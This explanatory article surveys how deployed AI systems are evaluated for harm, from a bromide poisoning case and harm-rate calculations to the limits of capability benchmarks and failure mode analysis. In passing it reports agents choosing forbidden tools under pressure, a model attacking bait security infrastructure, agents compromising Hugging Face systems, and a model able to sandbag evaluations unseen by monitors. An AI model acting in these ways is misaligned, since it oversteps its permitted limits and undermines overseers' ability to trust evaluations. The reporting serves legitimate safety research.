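# Evaluating deployed AI for harm: testing for misuse, finding who is hurt by failures, and monitoring after release

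## What is harm-focused evaluation, and what does it measure?

Harm-focused evaluation measures how an AI system hurts people or could hurt them, including who is hurt, how often and how badly. Evaluators test models before release and study chat logs, complaints and hospital reports afterwards. Capability evaluation, by contrast, measures what a model can do when researchers push it to do well. It uses examinations, coding problems and mathematics contests, and current models do very well at them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, leading systems match or exceed expert-level performance on standardised tests in subjects from undergraduate law to graduate-level science, but still fail at some basic tasks and sometimes give false information.

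A medical case shows how such harm can come about in ordinary use. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who decided to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the ill effects of table salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Too much bromide can cause psychosis. He came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His blood held 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

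The physicians never saw the man's conversation with the chatbot. They put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, and the reply included bromide. It mentioned that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The physicians suspect that the text the man read was about another use of bromide, such as cleaning, in which case the answer may have been chemically correct.

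Most of the field's basic vocabulary applies to this case. The relevant *capability* is explaining that bromide is toxic, which the model could quite possibly have done for anyone who asked about bromide poisoning by name. *Propensity* is how often a model does something in given conditions, rather than whether it can. Here, it is how often the model offers bromide without a warning to someone who wants to replace chloride. The physicians' single try shows that this can happen, but not how often. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes the same distinction between what models can do at their limit and what they tend to do by default. It adds a third property, control, which is whether safety measures still work when an AI tries to get around them. An earlier paper, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), separated tests for dangerous capabilities from tests of a model's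 propensity to use them for harm.

A *safeguard* is anything a developer or deployer adds to prevent harm, such as training the model to refuse, filters, account checks or human review. A warning about toxicity would have been one. When Live Science contacted OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the service terms, under which the product is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Evaluators could test whether such a clause changes anyone's behaviour, as they could with any other safeguard.

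The man wanted to be healthier, so his case counts as a *failure*, meaning harmful behaviour by the system that its user did not seek. A *failure mode* is a specific way the system goes wrong, such as naming a toxic substitute without asking what it is for. *Misuse* is deliberate use of a system to harm someone. Evaluators call it *abuse* when the target is a particular person, as when a user has a chatbot write threats to a former partner. The *harm* in the man's case is the psychosis and the weeks in hospital. Once somebody records such an event, it becomes an *incident*, a term that also covers near misses.

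The *harm rate* is how often a harm occurs, and it means little without its unit. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains dangerous advice and that a typical user receives 200 answers a year. If the bad answers occur at random, about 2% of users will get at least one in a year (1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200). The same system therefore has a harm rate of one in 10,000 per answer and about one in 50 per user per year.

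### From an output to an injury

A model harms someone through a chain of events: the model produces an output, a person receives it and takes it seriously, that person acts on it, and someone is affected. The person affected may not be the user. In the bromide case, the man harmed was the user, but the target of a faked nude image may never have used the program that made it.

The chain can be written as a product:

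injuries = N × P(output) × P(belief) × P(action) × P(injury)

N is the number of conversations, and each probability applies only to the cases that got through the step before. Suppose one in 10,000 of ten million health conversations contains dangerous advice, which makes 1,000. Half of the readers believe it (500), a tenth of those act on it (50), and a fifth of those come to harm (10). Because the factors multiply, an interface change that cuts the share of people who act from one in ten to one in a hundred prevents as many injuries as a model that gives the bad advice a tenth as often. Estimates of the later factors based on the average user may be too low, because people who ask odd questions, such as a man who distils his own water at home and runs dietary experiments on himself, may be unusually ready to act on the answers.

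Each kind of test gives evidence about some of these factors and leaves the others open.

| Kind of test | Link it observes | What evaluators record |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule) | Output | Share of prompts that draw a false or harmful answer |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system behave harmfully) | Output, under attack | Share of attempts that succeed |
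| Replay of past conversations with a new model | Output, in ordinary use | Share of replies that go wrong |
| Experiments and user studies | Belief and action | What participants believe, choose or do |
| Monitoring after release | Output in real use, sometimes belief and action | Patterns in how people use the system |
| Incident records | Injury, traced backwards | Who came to harm, and by what route |
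| Impact assessments | Effects across a population | Changes in jobs, trust, health and the like |

Most of the work so far concerns the first link. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites reviews of the field finding that most safety evaluations judge single model responses to researcher-written prompts. Tests that involve people or run over several turns mostly assume a malicious user. Neither group of tests covers the bromide patient, an ordinary person with an innocent question.

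With AI agents, systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, there are fewer steps between output and harm. When an agent deletes a file or sends a payment, the output is the action, so there is no reader who might find the advice odd and ignore it.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Google DeepMind, offers the most developed scheme for sorting these measurements. It divides evaluation into three layers according to what the evaluator examines. The *capability* layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including training data, outputs and filters. ("Capability" is used broadly here and includes how often a model makes factual errors, which is a measure of propensity in the stricter vocabulary.) The *human interaction* layer covers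 people as they use the system, including whether it works for them or affects them in unintended ways. The *systemic impact* layer covers the larger structures around the system and its users, such as an economy, a hospital's provision of care, or the natural environment.

The scheme draws on an idea from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to check each component of a process for faults and judge the whole process by the combined results. This method failed for complex systems in which software and people interact with a lot of freedom, because their interactions can cause accidents even when every part works as specified. Weidinger and colleagues apply this idea to AI, arguing that context determines whether a capability causes harm. Each layer of the scheme adds more of that context.

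At any layer, the evaluator chooses a target, turns it into something observable, measures it, and judges the result against some standard of "safe enough". Much goes wrong in the second step. One well-known set of tests for stereotyping counted associations between pairs of words, but critics later found that some of the pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were harmless.

The group follows misinformation through all three layers. At the capability layer, the obvious thing to measure is factuality. Evaluators check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or check whether each statement can be traced to a reliable source. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model repeats the kind of falsehood it has picked up from human writing. These checks give the percentage of statements that are false or unsupported, which is useful but only partly measures misinformation,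 because a synthetic video of a cat scuba diving will fool nobody and a genuine photograph with a false caption can fool many people. Evaluators therefore also try to score how credible an output looks and how much it would matter if people believed it, since fake footage of police violence, for example, is more dangerous shortly before an election.

Evaluation at the human interaction layer tests whether people are actually deceived, so it needs human participants. Researchers show people synthetic and human-made items and count how often they can tell them apart, or measure their beliefs before and after exposure. Some of the results bear directly on safeguards. In research on fake news, warning labels on some items made readers more inclined to believe the unlabelled ones, an effect psychologists call "implied truth". Labels on AI-generated pictures might have the same effect, but Weidinger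 and colleagues treat this as something to test, since the finding comes from research on fake news rather than generative AI.

The systemic layer concerns effects on a whole society, such as declining trust in the news or a buildup of synthetic material in the public record. Evaluators can use nationally representative samples of what people read and watch to estimate how much false content they encounter. They can also compare places with different access to a system, as one group did with activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Sometimes a single episode is large enough to see without statistics. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, and several news outlets reported the explosion as real. The US stock market briefly dipped, so even investors who never saw the picture could have lost money.

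These measurements come in different units (a share of statements, a shift in belief, a trend in a population), and no formula converts one into another. The layers don't have to be studied in order. Economists can forecast effects on jobs before a product exists, and psychologists can study why people believe false claims without waiting for the next model. The layers also overlap. A red team that attacks a chatbot learns about its outputs and about how much effort a person needs to get them, which is a fact about human interaction.

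### The model and the deployed system

People usually use a model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A deployed system typically has a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It also has an interface, tools such as web search or code execution, filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and a population of users, who may be professional chemists or lonely teenagers.

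Each of these additions can change a factor in the chain. The system prompt and filters change how often a dangerous output reaches anyone. An interface that displays sources or speaks in a warm human voice can change how readily people believe the output. Tools widen the range of things that can go wrong. The population determines how many people ask the risky question and how badly a wrong answer hurts them. The same measurement can therefore lead to different verdicts. For example, Weidinger and colleagues note that a factual error rate that is tolerable in a creative writing tool may be unacceptable in a news application.

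Different companies often build the model and the product, as when a retailer puts a customer-service chatbot on top of another company's AI. The model's developer then knows most about the training, and the retailer knows most about the customers. Weidinger and colleagues therefore give model developers the main responsibility for the capability layer and application developers the main responsibility for human interaction, while governments and other third parties are often best placed to study systemic impact. When a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the original developer may not know what systems have been built with it.

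Researchers define "AI system" differently, so the meaning of a claim about "system safety" depends on the definition used. In the 2023 framework, an "AI system" is a trained model, perhaps with fine-tuning and filters, that is ready to go into a product. For other researchers, "system" implies a model already in use in a particular application.

### Where the practice came from, and who does it

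Harm-focused evaluation took red teaming from security testing, in which an organisation has people attack its own defences so that it can repair them. From algorithm audits, it took the practice of checking a system from outside, often when the owner is reluctant to discuss it, and of looking for unequal treatment of different groups.

Harm-focused evaluation owes more to product safety. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, take medicines as one model. Drug makers test in stages before approval, and afterwards doctors, patients and manufacturers report side effects to public databases. One such database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. In car safety, the focus of measurement has changed over time, from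 drunk and untrained drivers to how well a car protects its occupants in a crash and later, in Europe, to the safety of pedestrians and cyclists as well. AI evaluation is far behind. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with it. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also describes the field as being at an early stage, with much to learn from healthcare, aviation and the car industry.

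Developers do much of the testing and publish results in the "model cards" or "system cards" that accompany a release. Governments have set up AI safety or security institutes (AISIs). The British one built Inspect, a platform for running evaluations, and in the United States the National Institute of Standards and Technology has piloted a programme called ARIA. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists evaluating systems, assessing system safety and assessing downstream impact as separate research tasks, a division similar to the three layers. Academic groups build benchmarks and run experiments. Civil society organisations test products for particular dangers, such as content that encourages eating disorders, and volunteers can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that includes the bromide case.

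Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that outside evaluators may face conflicts of interest when the companies they evaluate also pay them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions that cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

Published evaluations show a division of labour between developers and outsiders. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 sources from after release, 211 of them entirely the work of third parties. It covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, unequal performance and environmental cost. It left out joint tests with government institutes on subjects such as biological weapons, so its findings do not extend to those.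 Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously, but they cannot see where the training data came from or the conditions under which people labelled and moderated it. Only developers can report that with authority, and in interviews for the study they said such disclosures were a low priority unless product adoption or legal compliance depended on them.

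## Why does a capability score not show that a system is safe?

Developers announce new models with capability scores, which give some evidence about safety but don't establish it. A model that does badly at writing cyberattacks may be useless for carrying one out, and a model that does very well in medical examinations may give health advice that hurts fewer people. Researchers have found several ways in which these inferences fail.

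### A low score may only mean a poor test

A model that completes a task in a test clearly can do it. Evaluators learn much less from a failure, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or a little more training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore describes test results as a lower bound on ability. It argues that more testing cannot establish an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell when evaluators have found everything a model can do.

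Their best example comes from computer security. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, which are bugs that let an attacker write beyond the memory a program has set aside. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and a way of working through a problem. With the new scaffold, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

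The problem is somewhat smaller for a company worried about misuse, because its evaluators only have to find more than attackers will. They can start with an advantage, such as permission to retrain the model on dangerous tasks or a copy of it without refusal training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats. Evaluators also lose this advantage if attackers obtain the model's parameters, and they may not have it against a well-funded state.

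Evaluators can also underestimate what a model can do if they are less persistent than a real user. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* makes this complaint about Anthropic's tests of that model. The model failed some experiments and did nothing for eight hours of a 24-hour study. Mowshowitz objected that a sensible user would have stepped in, and that "what matters is what a smart user can elicit".

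Even a good score is hard to apply outside the test. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same set, but attacking a company's network is a different task, and the model may do worse at it or considerably better.

### The same knowledge, different behaviour

Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not show how it responds when somebody asks for something dangerous. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an article for the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should test each model before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed, and the second shows whether they work. At the time, most companies reported only one of these tests.

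Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models that are now outdated. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about weapons-related chemistry that are innocuous enough not to trigger a filter. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other three models with fewer than 15%. So o1 and GPT-4o had similar chemistry scores, but GPT-4o complied with far more of the dangerous requests. The study was a proof of concept, and it describes its thresholds for concern (60% accuracy and 20% compliance) as arbitrary.

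Testing only whether a model complies with dangerous requests would not be enough either. A developer that knows only that its model refuses most of them cannot say how much harm would result if someone got round the refusals. A weak model can also look harmless because it is unable to give dangerous help, and testing it would not show whether the same safeguards would hold on a more knowledgeable successor.

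Agents can also choose a dangerous method for an innocent task. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests for this separately from ability. Each agent gets a task and two simulated tools that could each complete it, with an explicit warning against using one of them. The permitted tool keeps returning errors, and the researchers add pressure, for instance by tightening the deadline or cutting the agent's resources. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of how readily a model uses the forbidden tool. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool a benign name but left its function and the warnings unchanged. These scores were largely unrelated to general capability. They are not estimates of everyday behaviour, because the researchers made the permitted tool fail.

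A more capable model can behave better than a less capable one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported tests in which the company gave two models the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation, with the surrounding security infrastructure as bait that they could attack instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra, its more capable successor, never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, in a simulated environment and without the usual cyber safeguards, but nobody could have predicted the result from the two models' hacking scores.

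### Context that the model never sees

Tests of behaviour are also limited, because some harmful requests look exactly like harmless ones. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of a phishing email, which may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, as many ordinary work emails do. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email had no access to. A developer could prevent this misuse only by making the model refuse to write any emails.

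They see the same pattern in disinformation. Even if a model refused every request for a false statement, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing later. Refusing would hardly slow the propagandist down. According to research they cite, true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and account monitoring. An analyst who can review hundreds of queries from one account has much more information than a model that must assess a single request. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, and for overreliance on medical advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. They also think the argument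 applies less strongly to bias and accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor's title claims more than their argument supports. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others elsewhere, and that blanket statements either way do not help. This reply is more convincing now that models act as agents. A chatbot that writes one email has almost none of the surrounding scheme in its context, but an agent that scans a network, writes an exploit and runs it has most of the scheme there, so training it to refuse is more likely to work. Narayanan and Kapoor also played down the danger from models that explain how to create pathogens, because the information was already online. That reasoning does not apply to a model that finds previously unknown software flaws.

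Later practice supports the narrower point that the same model can be safer in one setting than in another. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, reports that, based on its reading of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 5 behaves measurably more safely on the consumer site claude.ai than as the raw model that developers use through the API. Users also affect the results. In some trials, people working with a model did worse than the model alone.

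### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, so a developer's safety scores may not show that a system is safe either.

The study applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, so it can serve as a general capability score. The study then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with the capability score at a similar level is hard to tell apart from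 another capability benchmark.

| Benchmark (higher score = safer) | What a model needs for a good score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | To recognise everyday moral wrongs | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | To avoid common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | To give answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | To treat groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
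| Human-written jailbreaks | To resist prompts designed to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | To avoid echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | To lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. Suppose a company trains a larger model and announces a better TruthfulQA score. The improvement may be real, and users may get fewer false answers, but the company has not shown that any safety work produced it. Presenting it as the result of safety work is the "safetywashing" in the paper's title. The larger model probably also knows more about biological weapons, which TruthfulQA does not measure.

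The scoring formula can create the link by itself. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better and which has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

A model that is right with probability p and always reports exactly that confidence has zero calibration error, so its Brier score is just the refinement term, p(1 − p). That score is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time and about 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time. Lower is better, so the more accurate model scores far better even though both are perfectly calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

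*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks for the same property, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. One of the bias benchmarks, BBQ, includes questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

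Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety property often disagree. Two tests of refusal may rank the same models quite differently, and a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests better than a shared subject did. They do not take this as proof that the tests are bad, since "refusal" may cover several distinct behaviours. Models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which count refusals of harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a refusal score just by making its model refuse more requests of every kind.

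*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that, for agents, the link between safety scores and capability can depend on how evaluators score the same answers. The R-Judge benchmark tests whether a model can tell if recorded agent behaviour was unsafe. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly passes, had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 can also reward a program for always answering "unsafe". Such a program scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.690, better than five of the 21 models with usable results.

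Desai and colleagues' results also give a reason to distrust small studies. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 for their first nine models, but it fell to 0.16 as they added more. Ren and colleagues had only 26 models, so the exact figures in the table deserve some caution. The patterns Desai and colleagues found held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

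### Fewer failures per answer, more failures in total

Even if a more capable model makes dangerous mistakes less often, it can hurt more people overall if its use increases.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month and one in 1,000 is a harmful failure, for a total of 1,000 failures. Its successor fails only once in 10,000 answers, but people like it and use grows 50-fold. The successor gives 50 million answers a month and produces 5,000 failures, five times as many as before, although each answer is a tenth as likely to be a harmful failure. To keep the total at 1,000, it would have to fail no more than once in 50,000 answers, and a test with a few hundred prompts is too small to distinguish that rate from one in 10,000.

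People may still have come to less harm overall if the extra 49 million answers replaced bad websites and guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of comparison to assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology already pose. But somebody still has to deal with 5,000 failures instead of 1,000, and would not learn of that increase from the better scores. People who trust a system more may also bring it more serious problems.

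### How far the inability argument still reaches

A capability score is the best evidence of safety when it is very low. A model that cannot write a working exploit cannot give one to an amateur, however weak its refusals are and whoever is asking. This *inability argument* is appealing largely because it makes propensity, safeguards and context irrelevant. The Naptime result shows that a model scoring 5% may not be far from success, but no scaffold will make up for barely being able to program. The argument covers only harms that require a rare skill, though. Writing threats to a former partner requires no such skill, and neither did suggesting bromide to a man who wanted to give up salt.

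Capability tests also give early warning. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Published 11 days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. One was the evidence about Astra, and the other was an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

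Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such warnings are reliable, because a dangerous ability may appear at the same time as the milder one that was supposed to precede it. Astra provides some evidence for both views. The tests prompted action before release, but the model already existed by then, and OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite Critical rating in 25 days.

Capability tests could not justify releasing Astra. It scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. *Path to Astra* does not claim that the model lacks dangerous abilities. It bases the case for release on the model's behaviour and on safeguards, which include classifiers that look for abuse, restricted access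 to the most advanced cyber functions, and monitoring that can stop an agent. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards would have to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse, about one in 12.

Anthropic has moved away from the inability argument more gradually. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it judged the model to be below its next danger thresholds. According to a blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), it could not establish this from benchmarks and had to use expert judgement and internal surveys. For Opus 4.6, the company wrote a *Sabotage Risk Report* on harm from the model's own actions, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release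 that model but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

A weaker version of the argument compares a new model with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) makes a similar claim. *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This argument is reasonable, but it can be no stronger than the earlier assessment, and a less capable model may still behave worse. Anthropic tested for that separately, and rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

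A developer cannot use this comparison for a model that does advance the frontier. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) covers one such model, which the company released in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Both forms use the same underlying model, so a test of what it can do without those safeguards does not show which form is safer to give to a stranger.

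Low scores may become even weaker evidence of safety in future. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed it to evade the monitors in those tests, so the result is not evidence that it would do so unprompted. Still, when such a model fails a dangerous task, evaluators now have to consider whether it failed on purpose.

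## How are possible failures, and the people they would hurt, mapped before testing?

Evaluators can only test for harms that somebody has thought of, so before they write prompts, they need to map how the system could fail and who would get hurt. They can start from published lists of harms or borrow a method from safety engineering, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) or system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Leading AI companies seem to have done this fairly informally. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

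Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about drug doses. A language model identifies the product the customer means, finds the dose in the manufacturer's leaflet and states it in plain words. A filter checks the answer against the leaflet, and the assistant passes difficult questions to a pharmacist. What should the pharmacy test before it lets customers use the assistant?

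### Lists of harms

A harm taxonomy is a sorted list of kinds of harm. For each entry, the evaluator asks whether the system could cause that harm and who would be hurt. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) built the taxonomy in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* from 172 articles and frameworks, most of them academic. Two researchers separately recorded the harms each text described. The group then merged overlapping descriptions and sorted them into five types, which the table applies to the dose assistant.

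| Type of harm | What it covers | What the dose assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Reinforcing stereotyped or demeaning beliefs about a group | Treat a question about strong painkillers as drug-seeking because the customer lives in a hostel |
| Allocative | Withholding information, opportunities or resources from disadvantaged groups | Connect customers from poor districts to a pharmacist less often |
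| Quality-of-service | Working worse for some groups | Mishear drug names in an unfamiliar accent |
| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, or to someone's health, privacy or control over their life | Keep a chat history in which a violent partner finds out that a woman is taking the pill |
| Social system | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Lead pharmacies to dismiss the staff who used to answer these questions |

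The list is useful because a pharmacist might otherwise have thought only of wrong doses. It helps identify groups that the assistant may serve badly, though only measurement can show whether it does. But the list covers physical injury in little detail. A fatal overdose would come under interpersonal harm, in a sub-type called "diminished health and well-being" that also includes distress and damage to reputation. The taxonomy also doesn't rank harms by severity or likelihood. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that the literature they reviewed is mostly Eurocentric and that they left out important work by community advocates. They also warn that a list can narrow its users' imagination.

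In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) offer a meta-review of AI risks and a database that they keep up to date. A team can use the database to check for whole categories of risk it has missed. But the database only includes risks that somebody has already written about, and a general entry on false information wouldn't help the pharmacy work out which drugs or patients to worry about.

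*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) leaves more for users to define. Its framework, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the elements an evaluator needs to identify a case of AI harm and how they relate. Users can then add their own categories and definitions. The framework separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, so an overdose that put somebody in hospital would be classified separately from a dangerous answer that nobody followed.

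This flexibility lets a user leave out something important. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* started with ten categories from a taxonomy that CSET had made with its own framework, then added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The tracker rates each incident separately, so it still misses harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs.

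It is also hard to decide how far the map should extend. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that direct and indirect effects are difficult to separate. If a wrong dose puts a man in hospital, his daughter may lose wages while she looks after him, and the evaluator has to decide whether to include her.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

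A taxonomy names kinds of harm, but it doesn't explain how this particular product would cause them. FMEA starts from the product and works outwards. Engineers have used it since the 1940s, including on the space shuttle and in nuclear power plants. The usual steps are:

1. List the functions of the product, or the steps of a process.
2. For each function, list the failure modes.
3. Work out the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
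4. Identify the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10.
5. Identify what would catch the failure and score how hard it is to detect, from 1 (almost certain to be noticed) to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*, and deal with the highest numbers first.

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) recommends tracing effects both locally and in the wider system. For the dose assistant, the local effect may be one wrong word on a screen, while the wider effect is a poisoned patient. The standard steps do not separately identify who that patient is. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Participants wanted FMEA to cover this, so the table below has a column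 for who would be hurt. The scores in the table are invented.

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | People affected | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the dose | Says "daily" for methotrexate, which arthritis patients take once a week | Most tablets in the training data are daily ones | Poisoning, possibly death | Arthritis patients | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
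| Identify the product | Picks the wrong strength of a children's liquid painkiller | Two bottles have almost the same name | A child gets about twice the right dose | Children, and the parents who gave it | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 |
| Pass difficult questions to a pharmacist | Passes on easy ones too | The threshold is too low | A wait for a simple answer | Customers and pharmacists | 3 | 8 | 6 | 144 |

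The methotrexate error scores 8 for detection because the filter compares milligrams and may miss the word "daily". Needless referrals score 6 because they look like ordinary caution in the logs.

In the last column, the methotrexate error scores 9 × 2 × 8 = 144 and the needless referral scores 3 × 8 × 6 = 144, so they get the same priority, although one can kill a patient and the other annoys a customer. The formula lets a failure's rarity cancel out its severity. It also treats ranks as quantities. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has shown that it is three times as bad.

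The usual fix is to rank failures by severity first and use the other two scores only to order failures of similar severity. Methotrexate then comes first, the children's painkiller second and the referrals last. But a team with a small budget may then spend all of it on rare catastrophes while a moderate failure hurts people every week.

Medical AI benchmarks face the same difficulty when they reduce several harms to one score. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) counts a moderate harm as much as 8 mild ones and a severe harm as much as 24. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable. That is a reasonable aim, but a stable ranking doesn't establish how much worse a severe harm is for a patient.

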